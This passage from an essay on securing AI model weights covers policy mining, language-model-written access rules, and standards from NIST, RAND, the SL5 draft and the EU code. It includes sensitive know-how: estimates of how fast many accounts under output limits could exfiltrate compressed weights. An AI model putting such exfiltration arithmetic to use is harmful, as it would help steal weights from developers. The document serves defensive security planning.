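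The usual goal is the smallest set of rules that reproduces the permissions. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes two errors to avoid, granting more than the data shows and granting less. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly, and practical programs look for a good approximation.

To test a miner, researchers start with a policy whose rules they know, generate the permissions, hide the rules and see how well the miner recovers them. Bui, Mauvais and colleagues (2025), in *ABAC Lab*, collected five policies for this purpose:

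| Policy | Origin | Users | Resources | Rules | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Researchers' invention | 21 | 16 | 6 | 43 |
| Project management | Researchers' invention | 19 | 40 | 5 | 101 |
| University | Researchers' invention | 22 | 34 | 10 | 168 |
| Workforce | Company case study | 353 | 250 | 28 | 15,858 |
| E-document | Company case study | 500 | 300 | 25 | 32,961 |

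The two larger policies come from descriptions of software that real companies sell, though Bui and colleagues left out conditions that depend on time. A program generated the users, the resources and their attributes. Bui and colleagues explain that companies rarely share such data, even in anonymous form. Amazon has released some real access records, but one set identifies resources only by number, and another includes people with identical attributes and different permissions, so no set of attribute rules can reproduce those permissions.

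ABAC Lab is a collection of data and tools, so it has no mining scores of its own. It can show which permissions each rule grants and who can reach a given resource. It can also generate artificial logs with a chosen share of wrong decisions.

Sarghaleh and Hazrati ran a standard kind of miner on four of the policies and measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of granted requests that should have been granted) with recall (the share of rightful requests that were granted). A perfect score is 1. The miner scored 0.93 on E-document and University and 0.87 on Project management, but only 0.006 on Workforce, where they had to limit it to very short rules and a sample of the data.

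### Why mining can preserve excess access

Suppose three researchers moved from Elm to Birch last year and nobody removed their access to Elm's level 4 checkpoints. A miner that must match the existing permissions exactly will search for a combination of attributes that singles out those three, such as their office and the year they joined. One that is designed to produce short rules might produce "Elm or Birch, with clearance 4", which would open the checkpoints to many more people on Birch. If the miner treats rare permissions as errors, it may correctly remove the three researchers' access, but it may also remove access from people with an unusual, legitimate need.

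These cases look the same in the data, which shows only what people can do, not what they should be able to do. The usual scores don't help either, because they measure how well the miner's rules match the existing permissions, so a miner that reproduces every outdated permission can still get a perfect score.

Mining rules from access logs removes permissions that nobody used, but it can also remove a legitimate permission that people need only once a year, and it keeps any permission that someone used for a theft. It also requires a period in which people or programs already have broad access, which is a bad way to start with model weights.

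Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help a miner find correct rules. Sarghaleh and Hazrati consider a miner that keeps only rules that match at least 90% of the logged decisions, when 15% of those decisions are wrong at random. A correct rule will match about 85% of them, so it passes only by luck. Its chance of passing falls from 19% with 36 records to 2.5% with 200 and about 0.0002% with 1,000. Setting the threshold below 85% fixes this, but that limit wasn't reliable when the errors clustered around particular users. Outdated access at a real company probably does cluster, because one forgotten transfer can leave someone with hundreds of permissions.

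Mined rules are therefore best treated as a draft. Each project lead should confirm that the people a rule covers still need access before the company enforces it.

### Language models as policy miners

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested whether general-purpose language models could replace specialized miners. They generated random users, files and rules, gave the models the resulting decisions, and compared the models' rules with the originals. The initial tests had 15 users, 15 files and 10 rules, which produced 225 decisions.

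Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect in the first comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash was moderately good, and ChatGPT did poorly in three of five cases. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When More and Sural let Gemini 2.5 Pro write deny rules as well, its policy granted none of the rightful permissions in the case that had the fewest of them. Its accuracy there was still 87%, because 87% of the correct answers were refusals. A policy that refused every request would have scored the same, so accuracy is a poor measure when most requests should be refused.

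They then tried larger problems, with 20 original rules and about 10% of requests permitted. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt told it to reason step by step:

| Decisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The lowest precision in these larger tests was 0.17, from the same model with a simpler prompt and 4,000 decisions. About 400 of those requests should have been granted, but the model's rules would have granted roughly 1,500, about 1,200 of them wrongly.

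More and Sural reran the prompt when a result looked bad and kept the better answer, so a single attempt would probably do worse on average. A company could do the same, since it has the original permissions and can automatically compare them with what the model's rules grant. Even an unreliable model is therefore useful for drafting rules. The models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

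### Deny rules written from documentation

In learned access control, a model trained on past decisions answers some requests. Because the model can make unpredictable mistakes, designers may add fixed deny rules that override it. Someone usually writes these rules from the policy's documentation, and Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how often they are wrong.

The researchers removed the formal rules from the documentation of the five ABAC Lab policies. One researcher and three language models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, then wrote deny rules from the remaining text. The models saw neither the formal rules nor each other's answers. A program compared every deny rule with everything the real policy grants.

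Where the text stated an explicit restriction, 16 of the researcher's 23 deny rules blocked requests that the policy allows. The models did about as badly, with 63 wrong out of 109:

- Opus: 18 of 36
- Sonnet: 22 of 38
- Haiku: 23 of 35

The deny rules wrongly blocked requests mainly because of the word "only". In the E-document text, only the sales department can send, view or search invoices, but another rule lets auditors read them. Rules elsewhere in the policy granted 97% of the wrongly blocked requests.

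The example developer could easily make this mistake. If Elm's handbook says that only Elm's evaluation team may read evaluation sets, a deny rule based on that sentence would stop Birch's evaluators from reading the set that the two teams built together.

Without the check, the deny rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant, depending on the writer and the policy. Such rules can still look good if wrongful access is the only measure. In one test on E-document, the researcher's unchecked rules cut the share of requests that were granted when they should fail from 30% to 8%, but they also contributed to the refusal of 54% of the requests that should succeed. A company that adopted these rules would soon be adding exceptions so that people could work, and each exception could let through requests that should fail.

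Some deny rules had the opposite fault and applied to no request. There were twelve of these among the models' 113 rules, counting those not based on explicit restrictions. One rule restricted registered private recipients in a dataset where every private recipient was unregistered. A rule like this passes any test for wrongful denials, so the developer should also check that each rule covers at least one request.

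Testing a random sample of requests is a poor substitute for checking every possible request. If a deny rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about half the time.

Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, and all three models came from one company, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. But a full check takes little enough effort that a developer can run one without first knowing its own error rate.

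### Language models as policy writers

Language models can also write a policy for a program by reading its code. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do this for ten small applications, each in four programming languages, with five attempts at each. They then ran the applications to see whether the policies granted enough access.

With a simple prompt, 25% of the policies worked. The model often left placeholders where the names of files or databases should go. With an added instruction to use a wildcard for any unknown name, 90% worked. Adding unrelated project files to the prompt lowered these figures to 19% and 83%.

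Amazon's own tool, which follows fixed steps instead of using a language model, produced working policies for nine of the ten applications. Its policies allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times as many kinds of operation as the applications needed, depending on the programming language. The language model's policies allowed about 1.5 times as many as needed, and Amazon's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many.

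These figures are weak evidence about the safety of model weights, because Filieri and colleagues counted operations, not files. A policy that allows only reading, but from every bucket in the account, would score very well on their measure while exposing every checkpoint the company has. When reviewing a policy, a developer should look for the wildcards that made the model's policies work.

None of these studies of policy mining and policy writing used an AI developer's real policies. Sarghaleh and Hazrati used ABAC Lab's public policies and one they wrote themselves, while More and Sural generated their data at random. Filieri and colleagues used AI-generated applications and an open-source chatbot. The experiments can therefore show ways these methods fail, but not how often they would fail on permissions for checkpoints and training data. A developer could find out by mining its own permissions,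 asking project leads to mark the access that people no longer need, and counting how much of it the mined rules would keep.

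## What security standards ask for and what AI developers disclose

None of the main published standards for protecting model weights explicitly requires ABAC. The clearest recommendation, from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, is for organizations that run models built by someone else. Most other guidance calls for least privilege, which means giving people only the access they need for their work. A developer can achieve that with attributes, roles, or a well-kept access list.

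### ABAC in NIST's catalog of controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of security measures, called controls, for US agencies, and many companies also use it. It treats least privilege (AC-6) and ABAC as separate controls. ABAC is AC-3(13), an optional addition to AC-3, the general requirement to enforce access decisions. An organization that adopts AC-3(13) must base access on attributes, but it chooses which ones.

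Labels come under another control, AC-16, which requires an organization to attach security attributes to information and keep them attached while systems store, process and transmit it. The organization must also define the permitted values, log changes and review the attributes periodically. The example developer's signed labels and change log would cover much of this.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. AC-3 is in all three baselines, and AC-6 is in the moderate and high ones. AC-3(13) and AC-16 are in none of them, so an agency adopts them only if it decides its own risks justify the effort. Role-based access control is optional in the same way.

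An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular kind of system, and one for AI developers could make ABAC a normal expectation. NIST is working on a series of overlays for AI, and the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists controls for developers as one of five proposed use cases. (NIST gave the project this name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The only overlay available on the page is an outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants.

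In that outline, NIST (2026) plans to publish the developers' overlay as NISTIR 8605C and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The controls proposed for predictive AI include AC-3 and AC-6, but not AC-3(13) or AC-16. Their omission is weak evidence about the developers' overlay, because the list covers different systems and NIST calls it incomplete. The outline does propose a control for tagging personal data with its permitted purposes, much like the example developer's attribute for approved uses.

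The outline also assumes an organization has already adopted the moderate baseline. That would be a low starting point for weights whose theft could contribute to a catastrophe, though NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

### Recommendations that name ABAC

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends protecting AI models with role-based controls, "or preferably attribute-based access controls (ABAC) where feasible". It doesn't explain the preference or suggest which attributes to use.

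The guide is more specific about other protections. It recommends keeping weights in a separate, highly restricted zone or a hardware vault, limiting access to privileged users under two-person control, and having administrators work from dedicated secure machines.

The guide is intended for organizations that deploy models developed elsewhere, especially on their own premises or in private clouds. A developer could reasonably follow the same advice, since a thief can copy weights from either kind of organization, but the guide wasn't written for a developer's training jobs, intermediate checkpoints and hundreds of researchers.

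RAND's later guide to securing AI systems is inconsistent about ABAC. *Access Controls*, a background page, repeats advice from the software security nonprofit OWASP to prefer attributes or relationships over roles where appropriate, but the guide's own controls mostly don't follow it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends "role-based and privilege-based controls" for model weights. *Baseline Security Controls* bases access to sensitive data on "security clearance levels" but uses roles to decide who may start or change a training run.

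The guide implies labels for data but not for weights, since a clearance is useless without a sensitivity level to compare it with. I can't see a good security reason for this difference. A company that followed the guide literally could check a researcher's clearance before she read a level 4 dataset, then let her read the weights of the model trained on it because she has the right role.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

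*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced RAND's five security levels and identifies 38 ways to steal a company's model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not as a mandatory standard.

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it:

| Level | Meant to stop | Main new limits on access to weights |
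|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs it |
| 2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights stay on servers, and staff need a hardware security key |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use restricted interfaces, with a maximum number of people for each type of access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Storage is physically separate, and hardware limits how fast data can leave |
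| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage is on a completely isolated network, and everyone is supervised |

Level 3 is the first to address insiders, and it is quite different from a rule such as the example developer's. RAND would not let even authorized staff read the weights directly. They would have to use one of these interfaces:

- **Reviewed functions:** the security team approves a few operations that are hard to abuse, such as sending text to the model and getting text back.
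- **Limited output:** researchers run any code they like on a server that releases only a small amount of data. At most 100 people may do this.
- **An isolated network:** researchers work freely with the weights on machines with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. At most 50 people may do this.

Only 20 people may copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Nobody has permanent access. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability research software, don't meet these requirements because they give researchers the full weights.

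A company could write these limits as attribute rules, with a separate rule for each interface. It would still have to count the people who satisfy each rule. The rule "project = Elm and clearance = 4" could admit 20 people or 200, depending on how many the company has both assigned to Elm and cleared to level 4.

The limited-output interface also needs careful arithmetic. RAND suggests that total output could stay below 1% of the weights' size per year, and that each researcher could get 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. But those accounts could together release:

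50 accounts × 1 gigabyte × 12 months = 600 gigabytes per year

That is 1% of a 60-terabyte model. RAND mentions models of 1 terabyte or more, and for a 1-terabyte model it would be 60%.

The problem is worse for smaller models. RAND advises assuming that a thief will store each weight in four bits, which would shrink the 166.7-billion-parameter model described earlier to about 83 gigabytes. One researcher would need seven years to take it out, but 50 accounts under an attacker's control could do it in about seven weeks. A company should therefore set a total limit first, then divide it among its staff. The example developer's cap of 50 gigabytes per person per month would let one person take the compressed model within two months, which makes it far too loose.

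#### An indirect requirement for attributes

RAND's third level leads to attributes indirectly, through the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), a guide for US agencies from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Each of RAND's first four levels refers to a stage of that model. Under "zero trust," being on the internal network is not enough to get access.

RAND's level 3 requires the stage that CISA calls "Advanced". At this stage, automated controls on data consider "various attributes such as identity, device risk, application, data category", and access expires where appropriate. An agency at this stage also automates some of its data labeling. So a company that fully meets RAND's level 3 should be using both attributes and labels.

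This is an inference from two documents, and RAND doesn't state it directly. RAND also lists the requirement under the security of networks and other assets, separately from its measures for weights. The same part of level 3 requires devices to comply with security policies before joining the company's network. That check can happen once, when a laptop connects, whereas the example developer's rule checks the device each time someone requests a sensitive checkpoint.

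### What the SL5 Standard includes and leaves out

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is meant to enable AI companies to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It mainly addresses the case of a company close to automating AI research.

The most sensitive weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning and any other work that needs the weights would happen inside them. Only tested and signed code could run there, and researchers could not write and run code interactively. Each enclave would occupy a single facility.

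Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave. Unlike any access rule, this limit would work even if the company gives access to the wrong person or never detects the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The limit also assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, so it would do little to protect an adapter or a small secret dataset.

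Important operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian in the standard's highest vetting tier, partly to make up for the limits of private vetting.

Data from outside would first go to a physically separate staging area. Software would screen it for poisoned training examples and other content designed to attack AI systems, and people would review all or a sample of the flagged data. Current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the standard calls for research on better ones. In an ABAC system, a dataset that passed screening could get the attribute "screened = yes", and the system could block training jobs from using any dataset without it.

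The standard is an overlay on NIST's catalog. Its access control section includes AC-3(2) for dual authorization and AC-4 for the flow of information between systems, with two additions to AC-4 for human review and the detection of harmful content. It omits AC-3(13), which covers ABAC, and AC-16, which covers security and privacy attributes. The AC-4 controls can't replace ABAC because, as NIST explains, they govern where information may travel rather than who may access it.

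ABAC falls outside the scope of this version, which covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to add security features. Installing a policy engine takes much less time. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that handle secret information, and on other government baselines. It could still add both controls.

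The draft standard relies on several facts that an ABAC system would store as attributes. A company designates which models need the strongest protection, and this designation is a simple sensitivity label. People have vetting levels, programs have signatures, and AI chips prove their identity and firmware. But the standard doesn't require a single policy that combines these facts for each request.

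### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt them, and authorize only the software and people that need access. They also agree to review those authorizations at least every six months and to limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack special protection against theft. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

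ABAC would be a reasonable way to meet the authorization requirement, but so would a short access list that someone reviews twice a year.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) shows how a company might turn the code into its own policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and doesn't present it as ideal. Its measures include encryption, protection against insider threats and "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". A company could satisfy the last of these by monitoring everyone who has access, without reducing their number.

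The example also sets requirements for particular capabilities. Before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, the company would have to meet the goal of RAND's third level. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this requirement and that meeting it may not be enough.

The code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A checkpoint can stop being covered when another company releases a more capable model for download. A developer could use a separate attribute to record whether the exemption applies. The exemption shouldn't automatically lower the file's sensitivity level, because the checkpoint may still contain personal data or reveal commercial secrets.

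### What AI developers disclose

AI companies' public statements describe approvals, network limits and general principles, but give much less detail about how a system decides whether a particular researcher may read a particular checkpoint.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and announced more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which programs can run on staff computers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Restricting programs makes a device more secure, but it does not check the device's state each time someone requests a file. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require these protections to withstand sophisticated insiders, although insiders are one of the main reasons to use detailed access rules.

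OpenAI gave more detail about permissions in June 2024, when it described an internal service called AccessManager. The service sends access requests to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights needs approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. OpenAI's login system also checks for signs of risk when someone starts a session.

This partly resembles ABAC, because the policy can vary with the resource and the login check depends on circumstances. But people make the main decision in advance, and their approval remains valid until it expires. In that respect, it is closer to an access list with temporary entries.

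The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, with higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. This is similar to giving a model a sensitivity label based on capability tests, but the label determines the company's overall defenses, not which employees may access its weights. The company's paper on AGI safety, mentioned earlier, gives only the general principle of limiting access to those who need it.

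These statements are from 2024 and 2025, so they may not describe the companies' current systems. Thiergart and colleagues report that security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 Standard. According to the acknowledgments, contributing doesn't imply agreement with the whole standard, and there is no indication there that either company has adopted it.

The public record doesn't establish how common ABAC is for model weights. The companies rent much of their computing from providers whose policy engines can test tags, and they could use this feature without announcing it. They also have a good reason not to publish their rules, since an attacker could learn from them which attributes to forge.

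### Finer rules or fewer people

Some security experts would put much more effort into isolating the weights and reducing the number of people with access than into refining the access rules. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

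The argument for fewer people is partly arithmetic. Suppose that each authorized person has a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of an account to someone who will, and that these chances are independent. (The 1% is invented.) The chance of at least one such event in a year is:

- with 100 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%
- with 20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

An attribute rule doesn't change these figures if all 100 people satisfy it. The rule also depends on correct labels, up-to-date attributes and a policy without mistakes. A room with no outside connections depends on fewer things and is easier to audit.

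ABAC also suits a limit of 20 people poorly, because it automatically admits anyone with the right attributes. For its most sensitive weights, a company might do better to have its security team give an attribute such as "custodian = yes" to at most 20 named people, which in practice is an access list with an extra device check.

Limiting how many people have direct access to the weights makes research harder, because researchers need to work with models. RAND says restricted interfaces reduce this conflict. If most staff can run experiments without being able to copy the weights, the company can limit direct access to very few people without stopping everyone else's work. But RAND's experts disagreed about the output limits that some of these interfaces need. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

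An isolated room still needs rules for who may enter, which jobs may run there and what may leave. A developer also has thousands of other files, including datasets, evaluation sets, adapters and early checkpoints, and can't keep them all in a room that only 20 people may enter. Many of these files are small enough to pass under an output limit, so read permissions matter more for them.

I think the critics are right about the few files that would do the most harm if stolen. For those, a developer should first move the weights off laptops, reduce the number of people who can copy them and limit how fast data can leave. Attribute rules are more useful for the large number of files that many people need but not everyone should see. They can also help limit how many people have access to the most harmful files, by ending a person's access when she changes projects or her vetting expires.
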